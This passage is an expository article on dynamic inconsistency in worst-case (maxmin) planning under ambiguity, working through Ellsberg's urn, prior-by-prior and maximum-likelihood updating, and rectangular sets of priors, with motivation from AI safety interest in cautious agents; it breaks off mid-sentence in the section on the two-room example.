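# Dynamic inconsistency in worst-case planning by cautious AI agents

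## Worst-case planning and the idea of consistency over time

Dynamic inconsistency is a conflict between an agent's plan and its own later preferences. The agent picks the plan it considers best, but after learning something the plan had already provided for, it prefers a different action from the one the plan prescribes. Economists have studied such conflicts since the 1950s, often in people who grow impatient as a reward comes near. They can also arise in an agent that is unsure which probabilities to trust and so plans for the worst case. Some researchers want to build AI systems that plan this way because they expect such systems to be cautious, so whether those systems would carry out their own plans is a practical question.

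### A choice that fits no single probability

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, gives an agent a single probability for each event and a single number, called a utility, for each outcome. The agent chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that any agent whose choices obey a set of axioms he proposed acts as though it had such probabilities.

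Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), described an urn that causes trouble for this picture. It holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or green in a proportion nobody discloses. (Ellsberg's own colours were black and yellow.) Someone draws one ball at random, and four bets pay the following amounts in dollars:

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
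| On red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| On blue | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| On red or green | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| On blue or green | 0 | 100 | 100 |

People very often choose red from the first two bets, and the same people very often choose blue or green from the last two. Both times they take the bet whose odds they know, which are one third in the first pair and two thirds in the second.

No probability distribution produces both choices, whatever the size of the prize. If the probabilities of red, blue and green are $p_R$, $p_B$ and $p_G$, preferring red to blue requires $p_R > p_B$. Preferring "blue or green" to "red or green" requires $p_B + p_G > p_R + p_G$. Subtracting $p_G$ from both sides gives $p_B > p_R$, which contradicts the first inequality.

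These choices violate the axiom Savage called the sure-thing principle. If two options pay the same in some event, then what they pay in that event should not affect the choice between them. Both bets in the first pair pay nothing on green, and both bets in the second pair pay 100 on green. The payoff on green should therefore not affect either choice, which leaves the same choice between red and blue in each pair. Savage knew of "no other extralogical principle governing decisions that finds such ready acceptance", with one possible exception. Yet Ellsberg found that a number of thoughtful people kept to their choices after seeing the conflict, including Savage when Ellsberg last asked him.

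Ellsberg's evidence was informal, and later experiments have had mixed results. The survey *Decision theory under uncertainty* (Etner, Jeleva and Tallon, 2009) reports one study in which people's reluctance to bet on unknown odds disappeared when they priced a single gamble on its own. Whether a coherent rule can generate the pattern matters more to someone designing an agent than how common it is among people.

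Ellsberg used the word "ambiguity" for what sets the blue and green balls apart. An agent faces ambiguity when it has no single probability it is willing to act on. Many authors call this Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risks from unmeasurable uncertainties.

### The maxmin rule

One response to ambiguity is to keep every distribution that seems reasonable. In the urn, the probability of red is 1/3, the probability of blue is some number $x$ between 0 and 2/3, and green has the rest. This collection is a set of priors, also called a credal set, a prior being a distribution the agent holds before the evidence comes in. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, proposed that an agent with a set of priors $C$ should value an option $f$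 at

$$V(f) = \min_{p \in C} \; \mathbb{E}_p[u(f)],$$

where $u$ is the utility of the payoff and $\mathbb{E}_p$ is the average under the prior $p$. The agent works out the expected utility of $f$ under each prior, keeps the lowest figure, and chooses the option whose lowest figure is highest. This is maxmin expected utility.

If winning has utility 1 and losing has utility 0, the bet on red is worth 1/3 under every prior. The bet on blue is worth 0, because its worst prior has no blue balls. "Red or green" is worth 1/3, because its worst prior has no green balls, and "blue or green" is worth 2/3. The rule therefore reproduces both common choices, red over blue and "blue or green" over "red or green".

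The maxmin rule does this without extreme pessimism. An agent that looked only at the worst possible payoff would find zero in all four bets and have no preference among them, as Ellsberg pointed out. A maxmin agent still averages over the draw and applies its caution only to the choice of prior. Any interval for $x$ that extends on both sides of 1/3, however narrow, yields the same two preferences, so the set need not contain every conceivable urn. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, the set describes the agent's choices, as the single probability does in Savage's theorem, and it need not match any official list of possibilities.

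In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, the agent gives up part of the classical independence axiom, which they treat as their setting's form of the sure-thing principle. The agent can mix two options by a lottery with known odds. The independence axiom requires that if the agent prefers $f$ to $g$, it also prefers a mixture of $f$ with any third option $h$ to the same mixture of $g$ with $h$. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep this requirement only where $h$ pays the same in every state, and call the weaker axiom certainty-independence. They add uncertainty aversion, under which mixing two equally good options never makes the agent worse off. Together with routine conditions, such as transitive preferences, these axioms hold exactly when the agent follows the maxmin rule.

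The full axiom fails because mixing options can hedge. Bets on blue and on green are each worth 0 to the maxmin agent. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin and bets on blue if it lands heads and on green if it lands tails, it wins with probability $\tfrac12 x + \tfrac12(\tfrac23 - x) = \tfrac13$, whatever the urn contains. The mixture is worth 1/3 because a prior that is bad for one bet is good for the other.

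Researchers in AI safety have two further reasons to want a worst-case planner. The first is that the true world may lie outside everything the agent can model. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, argue that no tractable class of hypotheses can fully describe a world that contains the agent itself and other systems as complex as it is. A Bayesian agent in such a world can become confident and wrong. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives a simple example, in which an agent assumes that a sequence comes from flips of a biased coin, but the sequence is actually one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each long run, the agent puts about two thirds of its probability on the side that will not appear in the next, longer run. The second reason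 is that some mistakes are permanent. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. Yet nearly all learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any error.

A worst-case value is a guarantee only if the set of priors includes the truth or something at least as bad, so using a set reduces the problem of missing models but does not remove it. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) design an agent that maximises its worst-case expected reward, and they assume outright that the true world is among its models. They aim to discourage the agent from causing kinds of event that have never happened before.

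### Plans, trees and updating

The urn example involves one choice and one draw. Most agents act, observe and act again, so they choose a plan. A plan specifies an action for every situation the agent might reach, except those its own earlier actions rule out.

Suppose a fair coin will send an agent to room A or room B. In either room, the agent can take a safe option worth 0.4 units of utility or a gamble. The gamble's expected utility is $t$ in room A and $1 - t$ in room B, and the agent knows only that $t$ lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The agent has four possible plans: gamble in both rooms, gamble only in A, gamble only in B, or take the safe option in both.

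The information structure is the schedule of what an agent can learn and when. It can be drawn as a tree, which in this example splits at the coin toss into a branch for room A and a branch for room B. The agent chooses at the start of its branch, and the gamble resolves afterwards. At each date, the agent knows which cell of a partition of the possible states it is in, and the partition becomes finer over time. Mathematicians call this sequence of partitions a filtration. The agent knows the whole tree from the start. When it enters room A, it learns which branch it is on, but it always knew that it might learn this, and its plan already includes an instruction for this case.

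An agent with a set of priors also needs a way to revise the set. The simplest is prior-by-prior updating, in which the agent applies Bayes' rule to each prior separately and keeps all the results. *The Price of Relearning* (2026) works through a case with two hypotheses, H and L. The agent starts with a probability for H anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, then observes a signal that has probability 0.8 under H and 0.2 under L. The lowest prior becomes

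$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63,$$

and the highest becomes about 0.90 by the same calculation. The evidence favours H, so the whole interval moves up. In the two rooms the interval for $t$ does not move, because the coin toss carries no information about the gamble. An agent standing in room A still has $t$ anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8.

Other rules include maximum-likelihood updating, in which the agent keeps only the priors that gave the observation the highest probability. Economists have not agreed on one correct rule for updating sets of priors, and dynamic consistency is appealing partly because requiring it might leave only one rule.

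### Dynamic consistency and consequentialism

Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, define dynamic consistency for a pair of criteria. The agent uses the first to rank whole plans at the start and the second to rank the available actions after each observation. The pair is dynamically consistent if every plan that is optimal under the first criterion prescribes, after every observation with nonzero probability, an action that is optimal under the second. In their example of a violation, a drug regulator publishes an approval rule and then rejects a drug whose trial data meet every condition in the rule.

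Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, use a version of consistency over time that covers all plans, including suboptimal ones. Suppose two plans are the same up to now, and the agent will find the first at least as good as the second whatever it learns next. Then it must find the first at least as good now. If it will also strictly prefer the first after some observation it considers possible, it must strictly prefer the first now.

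Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, defines consequentialism as the requirement that preferences at any point in the tree depend only on the remaining uncertainty and on the payoffs still attainable. They must not depend on payoffs the agent has missed, events that did not happen or intentions it once had. The term as used in this literature is unrelated to the moral theory of the same name. An agent that applies the maxmin rule afresh to its updated priors satisfies the requirement because it considers only the branch it is on.

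Either property can hold without the other, though they are easy to confuse because expected utility satisfies both. For example, an agent that adjusts its later preferences so that they always favour whatever its original plan prescribes is dynamically consistent but not consequentialist, because two such agents could be in the same situation with the same prospects and prefer different actions if they had started with different plans.

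Impatience produces the opposite combination. Suppose an agent divides the value of any reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives, a simple form of what economists call hyperbolic discounting. Given a choice between 100 dollars in 30 days and 110 dollars in 31 days, it prefers the 110 dollars, because $110/32 \approx 3.44$ is more than $100/31 \approx 3.23$. Thirty days later, the 100 dollars is available immediately and worth 100 to the agent, while the 110 dollars is still a day away and worth only 55. The agent now prefers the smaller sum, even though it considers only future rewards and so never violates consequentialism. Robert Strotz gave the classic economic analysis of this kind of inconsistency in 1955.

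In that example, the agent learned nothing new, and its preference changed because the rewards came closer. Worst-case planning raises the reverse problem, in which tastes and discounting stay fixed and only information changes. Epstein and Schneider's axioms hold both fixed. Their agent ranks gambles with known odds the same way at every date and in every state, and it discounts future utility by a constant factor per period. A constant factor cannot cause a reversal like the one above, because the agent compares day 30 with day 31 in the same way however far off they are.

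An agent's plan can still conflict with its later choice. In the example from *The Price of Relearning*, a risky option pays 1 if H is true and −1 if L is true, and a safe option pays 0.3. With the updated interval of 0.63 to 0.90 for the probability of H, the risky option has a worst-case value of about 0.26, so the agent plans to take the safe one. Suppose it later forgets that interval and forms a new one, from 0.7 to 0.9. The risky option's worst-case value is now 0.4, so the agent takes it. The reversal comes from the agent's mistake of rebuilding its set of priors from scratch, not from discounting. The harder case for worst-case planning is an agent that updates every prior correctly and still reverses its plan.

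### Why a Bayesian agent keeps its plans

An agent with a single prior and Bayes' rule never meets this problem. Suppose it will learn which of the events $E_1, \dots, E_n$ has occurred. The law of iterated expectations breaks the value of a plan $f$ into pieces:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)] = \sum_{i} p(E_i)\, \mathbb{E}_p[u(f) \mid E_i].$$

Each term depends only on what the plan prescribes on its own branch. If the agent reached $E_i$ and found a better continuation there, writing that continuation into the plan at the start would have raised the total by the gain times $p(E_i)$, so the original plan would not have been the best one. The agent is therefore dynamically consistent. Consequentialism holds because the term for $E_i$ contains no payoff from any other branch.

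For example, suppose the agent facing the two rooms has a single estimate of 0.7 for $t$. Gambling in both rooms is worth 0.5, gambling only in A is worth $0.35 + 0.2 = 0.55$, gambling only in B is worth 0.35, and playing safe in both is worth 0.4. The best plan is to gamble in A and play safe in B. In room A, the agent compares 0.7 with 0.4 and gambles. In room B, it compares 0.3 with 0.4 and plays safe, as planned.

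The converse also holds, and economists use it as the standard justification for Bayes' rule. If an agent maximises expected utility both before and after a signal and is dynamically consistent, it must update by Bayes' rule. Dynamic consistency makes the agent's judgments fit one another but does not make them accurate. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) notes that such an agent may still be wrong about how the signal arises.

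A minimum over several priors does not split up in this way, because the prior that is worst for a whole plan need not be the worst on each branch. Lim and Park note that worst-case rules with prior-by-prior updating are in general not dynamically consistent.

Siniscalchi traces the difference to the sure-thing principle. Savage defined a preference given an event $E$ by comparing two options that differ on $E$ and pay the same outside it. This works only if the common payoff outside $E$ does not affect which option is preferred. Let $E$ be "the ball is not green". Ellsberg's typical subject prefers red to blue when green pays 0, but blue to red when green pays 100. If an agent values a plan only by what it pays in each state, the sure-thing principle and Savage's definition together are equivalent to consequentialism and dynamic consistency together. An agent with Ellsberg's preferences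 must therefore give up consequentialism, dynamic consistency or both in some decision problems. Siniscalchi's title refers to the fact that a theory can have any two, but not all three, of consequentialism, dynamic consistency and full freedom in how agents respond to ambiguity.

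## How a worst-case planner comes to abandon its own plan

An agent can keep its whole set of priors, update each one correctly, and still abandon its plan, as in the simple case of the two rooms.

### The two rooms

Before the coin falls, the agent calculates each plan's value for every $t$ between 0.2 and 0.8 and keeps the lowest value for each plan. Each plan's value is linear in $t$, so the lowest value is always at one end of the interval.

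| Plan | Value if $t = 0.2$ | Value if $t = 0.8$ | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble in both rooms | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gamble only in A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Gamble only in B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Play safe in both rooms | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The best plan is to gamble in both rooms. It is worth $\tfrac12 t + \tfrac12(1-t) = 0.5$ whatever $t$ is.

Suppose the coin sends the agent to room A, where its interval for $t$ is unchanged. The gamble's worst case is now 0.2 and the safe option is worth 0.4, so the agent takes the safe option. In room B the gamble is worth $1-t$. Its worst case is also 0.2, when $t = 0.8$, so the agent again takes the safe option. It abandons its plan whichever way the coin falls, and it could have worked this out before the toss.

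The agent ends up playing safe in both rooms, which is worth 0.4, while its original plan is worth 0.5 under every $t$ in its set. Once the agent is in room A, the safe option is better if $t$ is below 0.4. But the gamble would then be worth more than 0.6 in room B, where the agent would also have turned it down.

If the gamble pays 1 or nothing, the probability of winning is one half before the toss and anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 afterwards. Statisticians call this widening dilation. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, give a more extreme case. An agent has to predict a variable $Y$ that equals 1 with probability 2/3, after seeing a signal $X$ whose relationship to $Y$ is completely unknown. Before seeing the signal, its best plan is to predict 1 whatever the signal shows, which is wrong one time in three. But once it has seen the signal, every probability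 for $Y = 1$ from 0 to 1 is possible. Its best worst-case choice is then to predict by tossing a fair coin, which is wrong half the time.

### The dynamic Ellsberg urn

Epstein and Schneider obtain a reversal by adding one stage to Ellsberg's urn. Someone draws a ball, and the agent learns first whether it is green and later its colour. The probability of red is 1/3, the probability of blue is some number $p$ between 1/6 and 1/2, and the probability of green is $2/3 - p$. The agent compares a bet on red or green with a bet on blue or green, each paying 1 if it wins.

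At the start, "red or green" wins with probability $1 - p$, which could be as low as 1/2. "Blue or green" wins with probability 2/3 under every prior, so the agent prefers it. If the agent then learns that the ball is not green, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{red} \mid \text{not green}) = \frac{1/3}{1/3 + p}, \qquad P(\text{blue} \mid \text{not green}) = \frac{p}{1/3 + p}.$$

Once the agent learns that the ball is not green, the lowest probability of red is 2/5, at $p = 1/2$, and the lowest probability of blue is 1/3, at $p = 1/6$, so it now prefers "red or green". If the ball had been green, both bets would have won and the agent would have been indifferent. The agent initially prefers "blue or green" even though it will never prefer that bet after learning whether the ball is green.

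This reversal is easier to defend than the one in the two rooms. If $p$ is below 1/3, the urn holds more red balls than blue, and "red or green" was the better bet from the start. Some priors in the set favour the agent's original choice, and others favour its later one. In the two rooms, every prior favours the original plan over what the agent does.

### How the worst case changes

For a worst-case planner with a set of priors $C$, the Bayesian formula that splits a plan's value into branches becomes an inequality:

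$$\min_{p \in C} \sum_i p(E_i)\, \mathbb{E}_p[u(f) \mid E_i] \;\geq\; \min_{p \in C} \sum_i p(E_i) \min_{q \in C} \mathbb{E}_q[u(f) \mid E_i].$$

The agent must use the same prior on every branch on the left side, but may use a different worst prior for each branch on the right. For gambling in both rooms, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.2, because $t = 0.2$ is worst in room A, $t = 0.8$ is worst in room B, and $t$ cannot have both values at once. For safe play, both sides are 0.4. The agent plans using the left side, but when it reaches a room, it chooses using the inner minimum on the right.

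The gap between the two sides measures how much the plan gains from hedging. A low $t$ reduces the agent's payoff in room A by exactly as much as it raises the payoff in room B. Once the agent is in room A, a gain in room B can no longer offset that loss, and the gamble looks risky on its own. In the urn, green balls hedge against a shortage of blue ones, because every ball that is not red or blue is green. Learning that the ball is not green removes that hedge.

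Epstein and Schneider attribute the problem to options whose payoffs depend on more than the next piece of information. A bet on the room alone could not cause a reversal, because the agent would learn the payoff when it entered.

Grünwald and Halpern describe the two calculations as two games against a bookie who wants the agent to lose. If the bookie has to choose a prior before the signal arrives, the agent's best strategy is its original plan. If the bookie can wait until both have seen the signal, the agent's best strategy is to apply the worst-case rule to the updated set. In the two rooms, a bookie who has to fix $t$ before the toss cannot push the value of gambling in both rooms below 0.5. A bookie who can wait will set $t$ to 0.2 in room A and 0.8 in room B.

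Grünwald and Halpern conclude that there is no real inconsistency, provided the agent works out which game it is playing and uses the right strategy for that game throughout. By this standard, the agent in the two rooms makes a mistake when it switches, because $t$ is a single number that does not depend on the coin. But the agent cannot detect the mistake from its updated set, because the interval from 0.2 to 0.8 is the same whether $t$ was settled before the toss or after it.

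Lim and Park use the same game to show what would make the agent stick to its plan. Under standard conditions, a worst-case plan is also the best plan for a Bayesian agent with one particular prior, called the least favourable prior. In the two rooms, any fixed $t$ from 0.4 to 0.6 gives such a prior. An agent that updated only that prior would gamble in either room, as planned. But the least favourable prior depends on which options are available, so it need not match what the agent believes.

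### Why the three properties conflict

An agent with Ellsberg's preferences cannot keep both consequentialism and dynamic consistency in every decision problem. A short proof of this uses the choice between red and blue in two versions of the urn problem, one where green pays 0 and one where it pays 100. In both versions, the agent will learn whether the ball is green.

1. By dynamic consistency, when green pays 0, the agent ranks red and blue the same way at the start as it will after learning "not green".
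2. By dynamic consistency again, the same is true when green pays 100.
3. By consequentialism, the agent's ranking after "not green" cannot depend on what green would have paid.
4. The agent therefore ranks red and blue the same way at the start in both versions.

Ellsberg's typical subject ranks them differently in the two versions, which contradicts the last step.

The proof also assumes reduction, which means that the agent judges a plan only by its payoff in each state. The plan "if the ball is not green, bet on red" is then equivalent to a bet on red. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, points out that an agent might reasonably violate reduction, for example because it cares whether it learns the outcome early or late.

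Siniscalchi calls the connection between dynamic consistency and the sure-thing principle a folk theorem, with versions going back to Savage. Ghirardato's *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (2002) formally proves the related link between dynamic consistency, expected utility and Bayesian updating.

The conflict does not make every ambiguity-averse agent reverse its plan in every tree. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, note that the full sure-thing principle follows only if consequentialism and dynamic consistency hold for every way of dividing up the states. The requirement for a single fixed tree is weaker, and some agents with sets of priors meet it.

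The conflict can also arise without taking a minimum. In the smooth ambiguity model, the agent takes a weighted average of $\varphi(\text{expected utility})$ over the priors, where $\varphi$ is a curve that penalises low values more than it rewards high ones. Suppose the agent in the two rooms gives equal weight to $t = 0.2$ and $t = 0.8$, and uses $\varphi(z) = -e^{-5z}$. Before the toss, gambling in both rooms scores $\varphi(0.5) \approx -0.08$ and safe play scores $\varphi(0.4) \approx -0.14$, so the agent plans to gamble. Once it is in either room, the gamble scores the average of $\varphi(0.2)$ and $\varphi(0.8)$, about −0.19, so the agent plays safe.

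Savochkin and colleagues prove that, apart from two special cases, such an agent can satisfy both properties in a given two-branch tree only if $\varphi$ is exponential and the agent's beliefs meet a further condition. In this example $\varphi$ is exponential, but the beliefs fail the condition because the same $t$ governs both rooms.

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, challenges the standard argument's unstated premise that the agent expects to learn exactly what the theorist's tree shows. Hill imagines an investor in a company that is testing its only drug. The theorist assumes that the investor will learn only whether the drug performed badly, but she may think that the company could also publish nothing. Her choice today is then a plan for several possible messages, and she may expect to prefer one investment after some messages and a different one after others. Whichever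 she chooses today will match her later preference in at least one case, so the proof no longer holds.

Hill also proves that if the agent expects the theorist's tree, dynamic consistency restricts its initial beliefs to a form that rules out Ellsberg's preferences in that tree. Hill's account is a good defence of people when nobody has asked what they expect. It is a weaker defence of the agent in the two rooms, which knows that it will learn the room and nothing else. On Hill's account, that agent could be consistent only if it started with a different set of priors.

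Human subjects also run into this conflict. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (2020) reports an experiment with a variation of Ellsberg's urn in which subjects made choices before and after receiving a signal. Most ambiguity-neutral subjects satisfied both dynamic consistency and consequentialism, while a majority of ambiguity-averse subjects violated at least one.

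### When the plan survives

Whether a reversal occurs depends on the available options as well as the set of priors. Let the safe option in the two rooms pay $s$ instead of 0.4. The agent plans to gamble in both rooms if $s$ is below 0.5, but on arrival it gambles only if $s$ is below 0.2, so it abandons its plan when $s$ is between 0.2 and 0.5. A narrower set of priors shrinks this range. If $t$ lies between 0.45 and 0.55, the agent changes its mind only when $s$ is between 0.45 and 0.5.

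The original set causes no reversal if the gamble is worth $t$ in both rooms. Then $t = 0.2$ is the worst case in each room and overall, so the agent values gambling in both rooms at 0.2 from the start, plans to play safe and does so.

More generally, suppose that all the priors agree on the probability of each branch, as they do in the two rooms, and that none of these probabilities is zero. The planner then has no reason to abandon an optimal plan if a single prior is worst for that plan on every branch, because the two sides of the inequality are equal for it. If some branch offered a continuation with a better worst case, including it from the start would have improved the worst case of the whole plan, so the original plan would not have been optimal.

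Grünwald and Halpern give a condition that works for all decision problems. If the set of priors is rectangular, whatever the agent finds optimal after the signal was also optimal before it. A set is rectangular if it contains every prior that can be built by taking the signal probabilities from one member and the conditional beliefs from any member, possibly a different one for each signal. The two-room set is not rectangular because it contains no model in which the gamble is worth 0.2 in both rooms.

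Even with a rectangular set, an agent with several optimal plans may later abandon the one it chose if some priors give a signal zero probability. Grünwald and Halpern construct a case in which the agent has to guess which of three values a variable takes. Under one prior, a certain signal never arrives and every guess is wrong with probability 2/3. This prior determines the worst case, so planning either of two guesses for when the signal arrives is optimal. If the signal does arrive, only the other prior remains possible, and under it one of these guesses is wrong with probability 1/2 and the other with probability 3/5. An agent that had planned the worse guess will now change it. If every prior in a rectangular set gives every signal some probability, every optimal plan remains optimal.

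Rectangularity is sufficient but not necessary to prevent harmful reversals. In another of Grünwald and Halpern's examples, $X$ is a fair coin, and $Y$ is either always 0 or always 1. The set is not rectangular because it leaves out the possibility that $Y$ copies $X$. Still, whatever the agent finds best after seeing $X$ was part of an optimal plan before. Some plans that tied for best at the start do stop being optimal, however. If the agent loses 1 for a wrong guess about $Y$, guessing that $Y$ equals $X$ is as good at the start as guessing at random, since each is wrong half the time. Once the agent has seen $X$, it strictly prefers to guess at random.

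### Maximum-likelihood and partial updating

Prior-by-prior updating treats all priors alike, even those that made the observation very unlikely. Lim and Park point out that, in the extreme case, an agent whose set contains every distribution over the states may learn nothing, because if the data were possible in every state, its updated set again contains every distribution. Maximum-likelihood updating avoids this by keeping only the priors that gave the observation the highest probability.

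In the urn, "not green" has probability $1/3 + p$, which is highest when $p = 1/2$. An agent that uses maximum likelihood therefore keeps only that prior. Under that prior, a ball that is not green is red with probability 2/5 and blue with probability 3/5. The table shows the worst-case value of each of Ellsberg's four bets under each rule.

| Bet | At the start | After "not green", prior by prior | After "not green", maximum likelihood |
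|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| Blue | 1/6 | 1/3 | 3/5 |
| Red or green | 1/2 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| Blue or green | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3/5 |

Maximum-likelihood updating removes the reversal that Epstein and Schneider describe, since the agent still prefers "blue or green" to "red or green". But it creates a new one, because the agent prefers red to blue at the start and blue to red after learning "not green". Prior-by-prior updating keeps the preference for red over blue but reverses the preference for "blue or green" over "red or green".

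Suleymanov (2025), in *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, makes the case for switching to blue. The news that the ball is not green suggests that the urn contains few green balls and therefore many blue ones. In Suleymanov's model, the agent has a single best guess within a set of plausible priors, and it revises that guess by maximum likelihood before applying Bayes' rule. Even an agent that is indifferent between red and blue at first will prefer blue after the news.

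Maximum likelihood does not help the agent in the two rooms. Every value of $t$ gives room A a probability of one half, so all the priors have the same likelihood and the agent keeps them all. The gamble's worst case is still 0.2, and the agent still plays safe.

*Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach, 2015) proposes a compromise between the two rules. The agent chooses a threshold $\rho$ between 0 and 1 and keeps each prior that gave the observation at least $\rho$ times the highest probability any prior gave it. A threshold of 0 gives prior-by-prior updating, and a threshold of 1 gives maximum likelihood. In the urn, after "not green", an agent with a threshold below 2/3 prefers red to blue, and one with a threshold above 2/3 prefers blue to red, so either agent reverses one of its initial preferences. At exactly 2/3, the agent is indifferent.

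A compromise can also produce a reversal that neither extreme would. Kovach describes an urn with red, blue and yellow balls and a set of priors built from three distributions:

| Distribution | Red | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

With a prize of 10, the bet on blue is worth 2 at the start and the bet on red is worth 1. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the two bets tie at 2.5 under prior-by-prior updating and at 5 under maximum likelihood. But with a threshold of one half, red is worth 3 and blue only 2.5, so the agent strictly prefers red. Kovach considers this reasonable because the agent has discarded distribution 3, which gave "not yellow" a probability of only 0.4. Another drawback of discarding priors is that the agent's final beliefs can depend on the order in which it receives the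 same information.

All these rules compute the new set from only the old set and the observation. So after observing "not green", the agent ranks red and blue the same way whether green would have paid 0 or 100. To preserve both of Ellsberg's preferences, an update rule would also have to depend on what green would have paid or what the agent had planned to do.

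## Rectangular sets of priors and what they cost

An agent can also avoid reversals by keeping prior-by-prior updating and changing the set of priors it starts with. If the set is rectangular, the worst case for a whole plan always matches the worst cases on its branches. Few natural sets are rectangular, and enlarging a set to make it rectangular may change the agent's initial choices.

### Pasting beliefs together

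Suppose the agent will learn which of the events $E_1, \dots, E_n$ has occurred. Take any prior $m$ in its set $C$ and keep only the probabilities that $m$ gives to these events. Then, for each event $E_i$, take any prior $p_i$ in $C$ and keep only its beliefs conditional on $E_i$. Together they form a distribution that gives any event $A$ the probability

$$p(A) = \sum_i m(E_i)\, p_i(A \mid E_i).$$

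The set is rectangular if it contains every distribution built this way. Using the same prior in every position gives that prior back, so a set can fail the test only by leaving out some of these distributions.

In a longer tree, the condition has to hold at every node. Let $C_n$ be the updated set at node $n$, and let $C_n^{+1}$ be the agent's beliefs there about which node comes next. The set is rectangular if, at every node,

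$$C_n = \Big\{ \sum_{n'} m(n')\, p_{n'} \;:\; m \in C_n^{+1},\; p_{n'} \in C_{n'} \text{ for each next node } n' \Big\}.$$

The agent can combine any belief its set allows about the next step with any beliefs the set allows at the nodes that follow.

Epstein and Schneider show that rectangularity leaves a designer free to choose the next-step beliefs at each node. Pasting these beliefs together, working backwards from the end of the tree, gives the only rectangular set that has them. Applying the same procedure to the next-step beliefs of an existing set gives its rectangular hull, the smallest rectangular set that contains it.

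### The theorem

Epstein and Schneider impose five axioms on the agent's preferences at every node of a fixed tree:

1. The agent satisfies consequentialism.
2. At each node, the agent satisfies a version of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms for maxmin expected utility.
3. The agent ranks lotteries with known odds in the same way at every node, and delaying them all equally does not change the ranking.
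4. The agent is dynamically consistent across all plans.
5. Every event in the tree matters to some choice at the start, which rules out events of probability zero.

These axioms hold exactly when the agent has a rectangular set of priors, updates it prior by prior and maximises the worst-case expected sum of discounted utilities. The set must also be closed and convex, and every prior in it must give every event positive probability. The agent's preferences uniquely determine the set and the discount factor. If payoffs arrive only at the end of the tree, a maxmin agent is dynamically consistent if and only if its set is rectangular and it updates prior by prior. This result closely parallels the standard argument for Bayes' rule.

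Rectangularity is sufficient for dynamic consistency. Working out a plan's worst case branch by branch can combine beliefs from different priors, so it can give a lower figure than the plan's overall worst case. In a rectangular set, any such combination is also in the set, so the two figures are equal.

This lets the agent take the minimum one step at a time:

$$V_n(f) = u(f_n) + \beta \min_{m \in C_n^{+1}} \sum_{n'} m(n')\, V_{n'}(f).$$

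Here $f_n$ is the plan's payoff at node $n$ and $\beta$ is the discount factor. Raising the value of any continuation never lowers the value of the whole plan, and raises it if every next node has positive probability. The agent can therefore find the best plan by working backward from the end of the tree and choosing the best action at each node.

### The hull of the Ellsberg set

In the urn example, the agent first learns whether the ball is green. Its priors give green a probability $g$ between 1/6 and 1/2. If the ball is not green, they give red a probability $q$ between 2/5 and 2/3. In the original set, $g$ determines $q$, because red always has an overall probability of 1/3. The hull lets $g$ and $q$ vary separately. On a plot of $q$ against $g$, the original set is a curve joining opposite corners of a rectangle, and the hull is the whole rectangle.

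Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2022), in *Dynamically consistent objective and subjective rationality*, work out what the hull does to the two larger bets. After "not green", "red or green" is still worth 2/5 and "blue or green" 1/3, and after "green" both are worth 1. The worst next-step belief for either bet is that green has its lowest probability, 1/6, so their values at the start are

$$\tfrac16 + \tfrac56 \cdot \tfrac25 = \tfrac12 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac16 + \tfrac56 \cdot \tfrac13 = \tfrac49.$$

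The same method gives the values of the two smaller bets.

| Bet | Worst case, original set | Worst case, hull |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Blue | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Red or green | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Blue or green | 2/3 | 4/9 |

The agent now prefers "red or green" both before and after the news, so it is consistent. But it has lost its original preference for "blue or green", because the hull makes that bet's known odds ambiguous. The agent knows that the urn holds 30 red balls, but the hull allows any probability of red from 1/5 to 5/9, which corresponds to between 18 and 50 red balls.

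Using the hull does remove the earlier disagreement between maximum-likelihood and prior-by-prior updating. After "not green", maximum-likelihood updating keeps the priors with $g = 1/6$. In the hull these include every value of $q$, so both rules give the same beliefs. Bastianello and colleagues note that the two rules agree on any rectangular set.

Epstein and Schneider accept that the original preference is intuitive and conclude that ambiguity can make dynamic consistency problematic in some settings. They defend rectangular sets for problems where people naturally describe their uncertainty one step at a time, as economists often do when modeling markets.

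### The hull of the two-room set

In the two rooms, the coin is fair under every prior, so the only beliefs left to paste are those about the gamble. The hull allows one value of $t$ in room A and another in room B. Gambling in both rooms is now worth

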